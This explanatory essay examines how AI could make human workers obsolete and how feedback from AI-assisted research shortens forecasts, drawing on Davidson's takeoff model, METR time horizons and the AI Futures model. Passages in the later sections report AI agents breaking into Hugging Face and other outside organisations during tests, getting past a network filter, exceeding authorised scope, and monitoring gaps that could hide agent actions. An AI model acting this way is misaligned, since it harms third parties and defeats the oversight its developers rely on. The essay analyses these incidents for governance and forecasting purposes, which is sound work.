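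Drago and Laine expect AI to replace people in large office-based firms from the bottom up. Firms would first hire fewer beginners, then stop hiring them, and later use a recession or a bad quarter to justify layoffs. Managers would come to supervise more AI systems than people, until only the top executives remain. In some firms, the board would then replace the executives too. Drago and Laine call this last step their most speculative, and think long-range planning, taste and local knowledge might protect human chief executives for years. They also expect regulation, unions and sceptical managers to slow the whole process. The employment gap among young Americans in jobs exposed to AI looks like the start of this process, though it could have other causes.

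The remedy depends on who would end up with the power. If a few people controlled the AI, society could spread that control more widely. So Drago and Laine want AI that adds to what people can do and, in the longer run, answers to each user. They also want stronger defences against AI disasters, so that fear of such disasters doesn't become a reason to centralise power. If control passed to the AI systems themselves, which Kulveit and colleagues also consider possible, giving everyone a share of those systems might achieve less.

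The agreement between these two arguments is weak evidence for either, because Duvenaud reviewed early drafts of *The Intelligence Curse* and both works use Korinek and Suh's model to illustrate how wages might collapse.

### Whether people could keep authority without being needed

Retired people do little paid work, yet they own a great deal of property and have considerable political power. A shareholder doesn't have to be useful to collect dividends or vote at a meeting. So people can clearly keep authority without being productive, at least while other people still are. It's harder to say whether they could keep it if nobody were productive, because property and voting rights depend on the work of courts, officials and police.

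Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital isn't enough to keep power during rapid technological change. The English landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. But an aristocrat who had sold some land and bought railway shares might have done well, and today's owners can more easily spread their money across the whole economy. They might still lose control of how companies use that money if AI made the investment decisions.

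Laws could reserve certain decisions for people. Kulveit and colleagues support such rules but expect them to work mostly as stopgaps. The more a rule costs, the more companies gain by getting around it, and countries that keep the rule may fall behind countries without it. A company could also comply by employing someone to approve whatever the AI proposed. An article in Understanding AI argues that competition is unlikely to force decision-makers to abandon human review. One reader replied that people defer to experts all the time. Both could be right, since people can keep reviewing decisions long after they stop disagreeing with the AI.

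People might keep more influence if they had AI that faithfully followed their wishes. Such AI could explain a complicated law, warn them that their rights were at risk and help them organise. Duvenaud regards this as the biggest reason for hope, but he doubts it would be enough. People can all see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as they have before wars. Governments might also refuse to let citizens have AI that was very good at organising protests against them, while keeping unrestricted systems for themselves. Duvenaud thinks it is unclear whether better advice or stronger competition would have the greater effect.

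### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this picture in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They accept that AI may become as important as electricity, but they expect its economic effects to take decades and people to remain in control.

In their argument about speed, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products, deciding to use them and making the wider changes that make them useful. Electric power did little for measured productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and reorganise the work. Many people can also use AI without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5%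 of working hours. Where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slower still. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs in those tests included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

On control, they think an AI system should be compared with a team of people who also use AI. They expect few real-world tasks to resemble chess, where machines gain a decisive advantage from speed. They accept that a person who had to approve every action would either approve them without real scrutiny or lose out to a less safe competitor. Instead, companies would audit their systems, limit what those systems can access, make actions reversible, and install automatic shutoffs for emergencies. More and more human jobs would consist of specifying what AI should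 do and supervising it.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to encourage companies to keep control of their AI, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. They point out that Waymo, a cautious self-driving car company, did better than Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, which had worse safety records. They want regulation where companies can leave others to bear the consequences of accidents. Steamboat operators, meatpackers and mine owners competed by neglecting safety until regulation held them responsible for the consequences. This is a good answer to the claim that competition always defeats the law, but such regulation works best when investigators can trace an accident to a particular company, which would be hard to do for a slow loss of political influence.

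Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, although armies may face the strongest pressure to defer to AI. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they added that even self-improving AI would not change their conclusion, because many limits on its power lie outside the AI. The 2026 keynote makes an exception for recursive self-improvement, so it is less definite.

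### What 2026 has shown about adoption and control

The evidence from the wider economy mostly fits slow adoption. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* cited the writer Derek Thompson's observation that US growth was average, unemployment was below 5% and even some jobs that had seemed vulnerable were growing. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic uses over 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, yet has 55% more radiologists than when Geoffrey Hinton predicted, nine years before the article, that AI would soon outperform them. But in its first few years, a technology that takes ten years to spread may look much like one that takes forty.

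AI companies themselves seem to have moved much faster, judging by Anthropic's figures for the work that Claude leads. Cotra expected this of the AI industry. If she is right, Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of decades could hold for most of the economy but not for AI research.

As part of their claim about control, Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that AI would do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique, describes both predictions as already false or soon to be. On persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had objected in advance to tests of this kind,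 because people often give to charity willingly. The result therefore doesn't quite refute their prediction, but it makes it harder to believe that people are already close to the limit of persuasiveness.

The forecasting prediction is hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor defend it by noting that people competing against AI can also use it, so better AI improves their forecasts too. But a forecaster who copied the AI's answer would do exactly as well as the AI, like the chess player who defers on every move. A fair test would have to check whether the human team, with AI's help, beats the AI working alone.

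An incident in July 2026 also exposed weaknesses in monitoring. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. It took OpenAI until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, to realise that its agents were probably responsible. People regained control, and OpenAI later paused some of its training, so the company could still correct a mistake. But the test itself harmed another company, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to find dangerous behaviour in low-stakes settings before they trust a system with anything important.

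### Stopping before AI can replace people

People could also refuse to build AI that would make them unnecessary. In *Is it time for a pause?*, published on Planned Obsolescence, Piper (2023) responded to an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. She said it was most important to stop when the next model would be powerful enough "to obsolete humans entirely", and then to take as long as alignment research needed. She would also have preferred to slow down immediately, because researchers finally had models worth experimenting on. She was much more optimistic about a twenty-year transition than a five-year one.

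Piper was less sure that the proposed six-month pause would help. It was voluntary, so companies could ignore it, and perhaps only OpenAI could then train a larger model than GPT-4. If OpenAI alone stopped, its rivals could catch up, and it might then respond with an even larger training run. She preferred to require outside audits before companies trained dangerous models. According to a reader's summary below the post, Matthew Barnett warned that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a ban on large training runs, so companies could make a sudden jump when it ended instead of many smaller steps.

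Piper's later, longer pause would also require someone to recognise the dangerous model before training it, which is difficult if AI can reach adequacy without anyone noticing. A ban on new models would do little to stop companies from deferring to the models they already had.

A company that holds back alone gives its competitors an advantage, and this has already affected company policy. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had weakened its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some work later that year, but giving up a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a generation of models. Countries have a similar problem. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries limit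 AI and others don't, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence.

Governments could try to enforce a common limit. Kapoor and Narayanan think such a regime would constantly erode. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have required treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military force, even though such weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI methods are widely known, and Kapoor and Narayanan think rival states can match the best models within months. They would rather strengthen society's defences against misuse. Still, the largest training runs need huge numbers of advanced chips, which few factories can make. Governments could monitor these chips, at least until better algorithms let companies train equally capable models with far fewer.

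Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which they compare to nuclear deterrence. States would threaten to sabotage any rival's aggressive attempt to dominate through AI. This might restrain a government that didn't trust the others to keep an agreement. But the regime is aimed at a single bid for dominance, and sabotage would do little to stop thousands of companies and ministries from each letting AI make a few more of their decisions every year.

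## How feedback changes a forecast of the date

In an April 2023 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argued that because AI would speed up AI research, anyone who had pictured people doing all the research should move every milestone earlier, including the obsolescence regime. Her example was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard AI systems have since reached. She also expected AI to move from each milestone to the next faster than people would guess.

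Both conclusions follow from treating a forecast as a distance divided by a speed. A forecaster who puts a milestone eight years away has usually looked at how fast AI has been improving and judged how far it still has to go. If AI then helps with the research, the speed rises and the distance stays the same, so the milestone arrives sooner. If the help grows as AI improves, later progress is faster, and milestones that looked evenly spaced move closer together. Neither conclusion requires an intelligence explosion, because useful help brings a date forward even if returns to research are too low for progress to keep accelerating on its own.

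### Eight years at today's pace

An invented example shows how large the effect might be. Suppose that AI research would be fully automated in *D* years at today's pace, and that the research speed-up rises exponentially with progress, from 1 now to *S* at the end. When AI has covered a fraction *f* of the distance, research runs *S*^*f* times as fast as today. Adding up the time for every small step gives

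time to full automation = D × (1 − 1/S) / ln S

If *D* is 8 years and *S* is 4, the result is 8 × 0.75/1.386, or 4.3 years. The first half of the progress takes 2.9 years and the second half 1.4.

| Research speed-up at the end | First half of the progress | Second half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no feedback) | 4.0 years | 4.0 years | 8.0 years |
| 1.5 | 3.6 years | 3.0 years | 6.6 years |
| 4 | 2.9 years | 1.4 years | 4.3 years |
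| 10 | 2.4 years | 0.8 years | 3.1 years |

A final speed-up of 4 saves 3.7 years, but raising it from 4 to 10 saves only another 1.2. Raising it from 10 to 100 saves less than a year and a half more. These increases make a small difference because the early stretch, when AI still helps little, takes up most of the wait no matter how fast research becomes later.

The date also depends on when AI speeds up research. If the speed-up stayed at 1 for the first three quarters of the progress and rose to 4 only in the last quarter, full automation would take 7.1 years instead of 4.3. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much AI speeds up research along the way, not just that it will eventually make research four times as fast.

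Suppose there are four milestones, spaced two years apart at today's pace, with the last at full automation, eight years away. With a final speed-up of 4, the intervals shrink to 1.7, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6 years. Someone who had ignored feedback would see the first milestone arrive about four months early, which is easy to put down to luck, but the last would arrive 3.7 years early.

### Counting AI's help twice

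The easiest mistake is to count part of the speed-up from AI twice. Forecasters usually estimate "today's pace" from recent data, and programmers at AI companies have had AI assistants for several years, so the trend may already include some of the speed-up that the forecaster then adds.

Suppose AI already makes research 1.3 times as fast as it would be without AI, and this figure will reach 4 at full automation. A trend fitted to recent data puts full automation eight years away. That trend already includes the present speed-up, so research can become at most 4/1.3, or about 3.1, times as fast as the trend assumes, and full automation takes 4.8 years. A forecaster who applies the whole speed-up, from 1.3 to 4, to the trend counts the present speed-up twice and gets 3.7 years, about a year too short.

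The slope of the trend can cause a similar error. Research tends to get harder, so a trend may have stayed steady only because companies kept adding researchers, chips and, lately, AI. Extending it assumes that something will keep growing to offset the difficulty, so more AI help might only keep the trend going. If a forecaster uses only the last year or two because progress was faster then, AI may already account for part of that speed.

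In principle, a forecaster can correct for this by removing AI's contribution from the recent pace of progress, then adding the contribution expected in each future year. But nobody knows the present contribution well. Anthropic reports no sustained twofold acceleration, so the current speed-up could be anything from none to just under twofold. If the speed-up eventually reaches fourfold and extrapolating the trend gives eight years, that uncertainty alone shifts the corrected forecast between 4.3 and nearly 5.8 years.

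### Inputs that can't keep growing

A forecast can also give too early a date if it extends a trend that depends on ever more chips, money and staff. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert review written with advice from more than 30 countries and international organisations, estimates that the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Better algorithms have made that compute two to six times as effective each year.

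If compute grows fivefold a year, the largest training runs in 2030 would use about 3,000 times as much as in 2025. Bengio and colleagues consider the present growth rate technically feasible until about then. But in their summary, the growth by 2030 that avoids hard limits on energy, chips and data is only 125-fold. The two figures differ by two years of growth at the historical rate, which is a lot for a forecast that extends only to 2030.

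Some of the growth comes from sources that companies can use only once. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that a single AI company may own between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips. A company with 40% can multiply its share by at most 2.5, and after that its compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Spending is also limited. The largest training runs cost about $500 million in compute. If that cost tripled every year (an illustrative rate), a single run would pass $1 trillion, or about 1% of world output, in seven years.

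Staff is different, because AI could substitute for more researchers directly. It can't so easily substitute for chips.

Suppose software efficiency triples each year and compute grows fivefold, for combined growth of 15-fold a year. If compute growth then drops to twofold, combined growth falls to sixfold, and progress that would have taken eight years takes 12. If software progress also slows in proportion, because researchers need compute for experiments, the same progress takes almost 19 years. This is a real possibility, since Cunningham and colleagues note that progress in algorithms has historically depended on continued growth in compute.

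If AI's help then sped up all progress, with the speedup rising to fourfold as in the first example, the 12 years would become 6.5. A forecaster who ignored both effects would have said eight years, which is fairly close only because the two effects happen to roughly offset each other.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) built an early model that included both the growth of inputs and the help from AI. He asked how many years would pass between when AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could take over the rest, which he called the takeoff speed. Cotra, then his colleague at Open Philanthropy, took her claim about milestones from his analysis, so the claim and the model are not independent evidence.

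Davidson weighted tasks by how much people earned from them in 2020. Cognitive tasks included everything a person could do remotely and the thinking in physical jobs, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak. "Readily" meant that organisations would profit from using AI for the task, that they could make the necessary changes within a year, and that there was enough compute to replace everyone who did it. He admitted that the 20% starting point was fairly arbitrary, but AI at that level could add roughly $10 trillion a year to the world economy. The end point falls short of the obsolescence regime because it leaves out physical work.

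The model tracks "effective compute", meaning the compute in the largest training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. It grows through better algorithms, more computation per dollar and more spending. Davidson's best guess was that training AI that can do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can do 20% of them, but he thought anything from 10 to 100 million times was plausible. The evidence was thin. Comparing brain sizes and abilities in people and animals suggested a factor of about 100, while the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 suggested about 100,000.

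He then estimated how fast effective compute would grow. He assumed that spending would jump once investors "woke up" to AI's potential, which would happen when AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks. AI would also take over more of the research on software and chips. If it did half the tasks in an area of research, people could concentrate on the other half, which would at least double the output. Amdahl's law would limit the gain to a doubling, but with unlimited AI labour output might rise eightfold, assuming that plentiful work on the automated tasks can partly make up for scarce work on the rest.

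| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate, with people doing all the research | 8 |
| Further bottlenecks added, people still doing all the research | 12 |
| AI helps with research and the economy | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varying inputs | 3 |

AI's help therefore cut the time by a factor of about 2.5 and also brought forward the date of full automation. Cotra's earlier model, Bio Anchors, estimated the compute needed for such AI from comparisons with brains and evolution. With the same assumptions about the compute needed, Davidson's median date for full automation of cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than in Cotra's model. In his central scenario, AI's help accounted for about six years of difference between the two models, and faster growth in spending accounted for about two.

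If the compute needed for full automation is fixed, a slower takeoff means that full automation arrives earlier. The full *Takeoff speeds report* explains that earlier systems then do more to speed up AI development. Likewise, in the eight-year example, full automation takes 4.3 years if AI helps from the start. If AI helps only in the last quarter of the progress, the period of AI help is shorter, at 1.1 years, but full automation takes 7.1 years. So a world in which AI's influence builds gradually for years might reach the obsolescence regime before a world in which little seems to happen until late.

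Davidson's model depends heavily on how much compute full automation requires. When he lowered the median requirement by a factor of 100,000, the median date moved from 2043 to 2034 and the median takeoff shortened to 1.7 years. One reader, commenting on *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, reported a run in which AI automated 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026. Anthropic's figure of 26% for August 2026 looks close to this, but it counts work that Claude leads while people supervise, whereas Davidson's measure requires AI to replace the people.

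Later evidence has made some of Davidson's inputs look cautious. He assumed that software efficiency for training advanced AI doubled every 2.5 years, and said that a faster rate could bring the date forward by two to five years. Cunningham and colleagues report that, on one measure, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means efficiency doubled about every nine months. Progress in matching an old, small model may not carry over to the most advanced ones, however. AI companies have also announced data-centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, so the jump in spending that Davidson expected seems to have begun.

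Davidson's model has no separate input for data and puts all cognitive tasks on a single scale of difficulty, whereas Cunningham and colleagues allow for a shortage of data and for AI that improves mainly at optimising algorithms. Several research milestones could therefore pass in quick succession while automation of the rest of the economy lagged. Their test of the feedback also relies on quantities that companies could measure now, but Davidson had to guess how much compute full automation requires. Davidson's date of 2043 is best read as a result from 2023, and his finding about how much feedback shortened the wait is of more lasting use.

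### Why early dates bunch together and late ones spread out

The strength of the feedback and the distance to full automation are both uncertain. Suppose a forecaster thinks full automation is 4, 8 or 16 years away at today's pace, that the final speed-up will be a factor of 1.5, 4 or 10, and that all nine combinations are equally likely. Suppose also that shortages of chips, power or money might halve the pace after four years. The second number in each cell is the result if they do.

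| Distance at today's pace | Final speed-up of 1.5 | Final speed-up of 4 | Final speed-up of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 3.3 / 3.3 | 2.2 / 2.2 | 1.6 / 1.6 |
| 8 years | 6.6 / 9.2 | 4.3 / 4.7 | 3.1 / 3.1 |
| 16 years | 13.2 / 22.3 | 8.7 / 13.3 | 6.3 / 8.5 |

Even without a shortage, seven of the nine results fall within seven years, and the other two take up to 13. When feedback is strong, AI covers even very different distances within a short period, but when it is weak, the finishing times are far apart. A shortage lengthens only the cases in which AI has not finished by year four. It raises the median only slightly, from 4.3 years to 4.7, but raises the average from 5.5 to 7.6 and the longest wait from 13 to 22.

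Treating the combinations as equally likely probably understates the spread of dates. In Davidson's simulations, AI that was easier to develop also had a shorter and faster takeoff, partly because companies could still greatly enlarge their training runs by using a larger share of existing chips. Short distances and fast progress therefore tended to go together. His dates are lopsided in the same way as those in the table. He gave a 10% chance of full automation of cognitive tasks before about 2030, a 50% chance by 2043 and an 80% chance by 2070, with at least a 10% chance that it would take until 2100 or later.

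A median alone does not show this shape. Two forecasters could both give a median of 2035 while one saw a real chance of 2028 and the other saw almost none. As years pass without the milestone, the forecast should also move later by more than the number of years that have passed, because the delay rules out the fast scenarios first.

The OECD worked with Bengio and colleagues on four scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. They consider all four plausible, which leaves the outlook similarly open. Even if progress accelerates, AI in 2030 still largely lags behind people at physical tasks, so the obsolescence regime would not have begun, although AI might match people at most or all cognitive work.

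### Could six years of progress fit into two?

METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute on how likely forecasters think a large acceleration is. The study surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

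The median answer was 20% among the AI forecasting experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups thought better methods applied after initial training were the most likely source of acceleration, and both doubted that physical compute would speed up much.

The researchers then asked both groups for the same estimate, assuming that AI had beaten human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, moving to 20.5%. Bengio and colleagues' summary of the study mentions the rise to 18% but omits how little the experts' median changed, which is at least as interesting.

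If one person had given these answers, an estimate of 20% that hardly changed would mean that they either already expected such AI or thought it made little difference. The same need not be true of medians across a group. But the superforecasters' answers suggest that they thought month-long projects mattered and were unsure whether AI would be able to complete them in time.

Both groups would have learned little from AI succeeding at day-long research tasks on RE-Bench, an existing benchmark, because many participants expected AI to master it by 2027 anyway. But the experts thought the acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical even in that case.

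METR considers the results only suggestive. The sample was tiny and not representative of AI experts, and on some questions the answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Some participants may also have understood the definition of acceleration differently.

The question also requires a large acceleration. In the eight-year example with a final speed-up of 4, the last two years before full automation contain about five years of progress at today's pace. That would fall just short of the question's threshold, even though feedback had cut the wait from eight years to 4.3. A forecaster can give a low answer to the survey and still have good reason to make a forecast date several years earlier. The deadline lowers the answers further, since a strong acceleration that began in 2028 would come too late to count.

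### Feedback that delays

Progress in AI can also slow itself down, because more capable AI increases the demand for chips and a chip factory takes three to five years to build. If companies ordered a factory at the start of the eight-year example, it might open after AI research had been fully automated. Electricity is a less immediate problem. Bengio and colleagues expect the largest training runs in 2030 to need 4 to 16 gigawatts, and think the United States can probably support runs of around 10 gigawatts.

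Regulation is likely to delay automation of the economy more than automation of AI research. Healthcare AI that matches human diagnosis in research settings often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training before hospitals use it widely. A company that uses AI to write its own training code doesn't need that approval. The time between automated research and the obsolescence regime could therefore grow even as research milestones come closer together.

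Accidents have recently had a more direct effect. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided case by case what could resume. OpenAI said in August that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had also paused some training of its latest models. The pause covered models intended for release that were undergoing reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that smaller runs resumed first. The largest planned run stayed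 on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

Anthropic announced its own pause on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had stopped using its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, after its models breached outside organisations during tests. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress, and for global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Having evaluators does not in itself slow AI progress, though it may make a future pause more likely.

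OpenAI soon had to stop again after an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India. The company paused training and tool use for its most capable models. On 28 September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

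The second pause was short. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, although OpenAI did not say so until 23 October. During the pause, OpenAI barred internet access, set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found, so AI helped to restart AI training. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It is the first public model that OpenAI has rated "High" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI development. About a month after the shelved release was due, customers therefore had a successor that OpenAI considers a greater help to AI research.

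These pauses probably delayed full automation very little. Stopping all progress for three weeks would delay a milestone by three weeks, but OpenAI stopped much less than that. It stressed in September that the summer pause "did not halt all research", and its competitors could carry on. The new safeguards may cause a longer delay than the pauses. Fortune reports that they add an average of 20% to the compute needed for parts of training. If they added 20% to all of training, and compute kept growing fivefold a year, a company would make up the difference in about six weeks.

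Delays that recur with every new generation of models would matter more. Suppose that in the eight-year example, with a final speed-up of 4, companies stopped for a three-month safety review after each of the four milestones, and full automation counted only once the last review was over. The total would rise from 4.3 years to 5.3. The review would lengthen the first gap by 15% and the last by more than 40%, because the gaps get shorter while the review still takes three months. Companies would therefore give up the most progress during the last review and have the most to gain by skipping it.

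More incidents could force such delays on them. In October METR and Redwood Research disclosed several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood Research have not verified the fixes.

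## What current forecasts say and how each is made

Published forecasts put automated AI research or human-level AI anywhere from 2027 to the next century, and recent pauses in training matter little compared with that range. Some forecasters extend a trend, while others simulate the feedback between AI progress and AI research, collect answers from many people or rely on their own judgement. Very few give a date for the obsolescence regime itself. Most forecasts concern programming, AI research or office work, which AI would probably automate earlier.

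### Extending METR's trend

The best-known trend is in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, regardless of how long the model takes. METR runs each model on tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, usually six times per task, and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours.

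To get a date from this, a forecaster needs a doubling time and a horizon to use as the milestone. If the milestone is a working year of 2,000 hours, it is 7.4 doublings from 12 hours. The table also shows the horizon that each doubling time implied for the end of 2026, starting from five hours in January.

| Data used | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Horizon reaches a working year |
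|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours | May 2030 |
| From 2024, original tasks | 118 days | 43 hours | June 2028 |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours | March 2028 |
| From 2024, updated tasks | 89 days | 86 hours | November 2027 |

The 89-day doubling time comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and Cotra gives the others in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Later readings are mostly around four months. All four rows draw on overlapping data, yet the dates in the last column span two and a half years. These dates may be too late, because the trend doesn't account for AI helping more with research in the future.

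METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Only 19 tasks in its updated set would take a person more than eight hours, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least once and four every time. The 95% confidence interval for its time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, going from the low end of that interval to the high end would take more than 14 months.

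Even an accurate time horizon of a year would not mean that AI could replace a researcher. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, points out that METR's tasks have clear instructions and that coding is only part of AI research. The people METR times are also new to the code they work on. Someone who knew the code well might finish some tasks in as little as a tenth of the time, which would set the trend back by about 13 months. The horizon is also measured at a 50% success rate, which is low for a replacement. According to a rule of thumb that METR uses, a model that succeeds half the time on a set of tasks will always succeed at a third of them, sometimes succeed at another third, where trying again can help, and never succeed at the rest.

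Cotra suggests that a much shorter horizon might be enough, because projects that take months usually break down into smaller pieces, while a one-hour debugging task is hard to divide among several people. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could plan and divide the work while others carried it out, and the team might keep making progress on a project of any size. She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. So nobody knows whether replacing researchers requires a horizon of two weeks or several years, or whether any horizon would be enough.

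### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, simulates the feedback that a simple trend leaves out. Its main milestone is the automated coder, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In Cotra's terms, this is parity in software engineering.

Each simulation tracks effective compute, as Davidson's model does. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more coding tasks, starting with the easiest. The share it has taken over follows an S-shaped curve that eventually reaches 100%. AI's research taste also improves. More coding labour and better taste speed up software progress, which raises effective compute further. Since August 2026 the model has also simulated the training runs that companies need before they can benefit from better software, which makes very fast progress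 after the automated coder arrives less likely. Running the simulation many times with different inputs gives a range of dates.

The hardest input to estimate is how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The forecasters first inferred it from METR's time horizon. In April 2026, Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that he had lowered the horizon he required of an automated coder, at 80% success, from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. At the new rate, the lower requirement brings the date forward by about six months, and the faster doubling brings it forward another 15 months over ten doublings. His median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

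In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added a method they prefer, based on how much AI speeds up coding at AI companies. A speed-up of 1 means AI doesn't help, so they subtract 1 and assume the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 in August 2026, a remainder that doubles every five months, and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

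| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time | Speed-up required | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 12 months | 20 | November 2030 |

The first row uses Kokotajlo's medians, and the others change one input at a time. The speed-up of 1.04 is roughly the lowest he considers possible. It comes from a METR study that probably underestimated the speed-up. The required speed-up of 32 is the full model's median. The 12-month doubling time is an invented pessimistic case.

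The evidence for the doubling time is poor. Thirty of the heaviest users of Claude Code at Anthropic reported a median speed-up of 1.25 with a model from September 2025. In the company's 2026 staff survey, the average was 4 with Mythos Preview. If the two figures are comparable, the speed-up minus 1 doubled about every two months. But the surveys covered different groups and used different kinds of average. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time, partly because Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend and partly out of deference to colleagues.

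Another method uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much the company will be earning when it first has an automated coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much compute a company sets aside for customers.

The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the same forecasters hadn't chosen the inputs for all three. AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. All three methods also feed into the same simulation. The update corrected one error in that simulation, which had assumed that AI contributed nothing to the present pace of progress. This was close to counting AI's help twice,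 and it made the dates too early.

The forecasters then adjust the results by hand. Lifland moves his dates later in case the model contains mistakes or data runs short. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Since August, the forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't account for regulation or for pauses like those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

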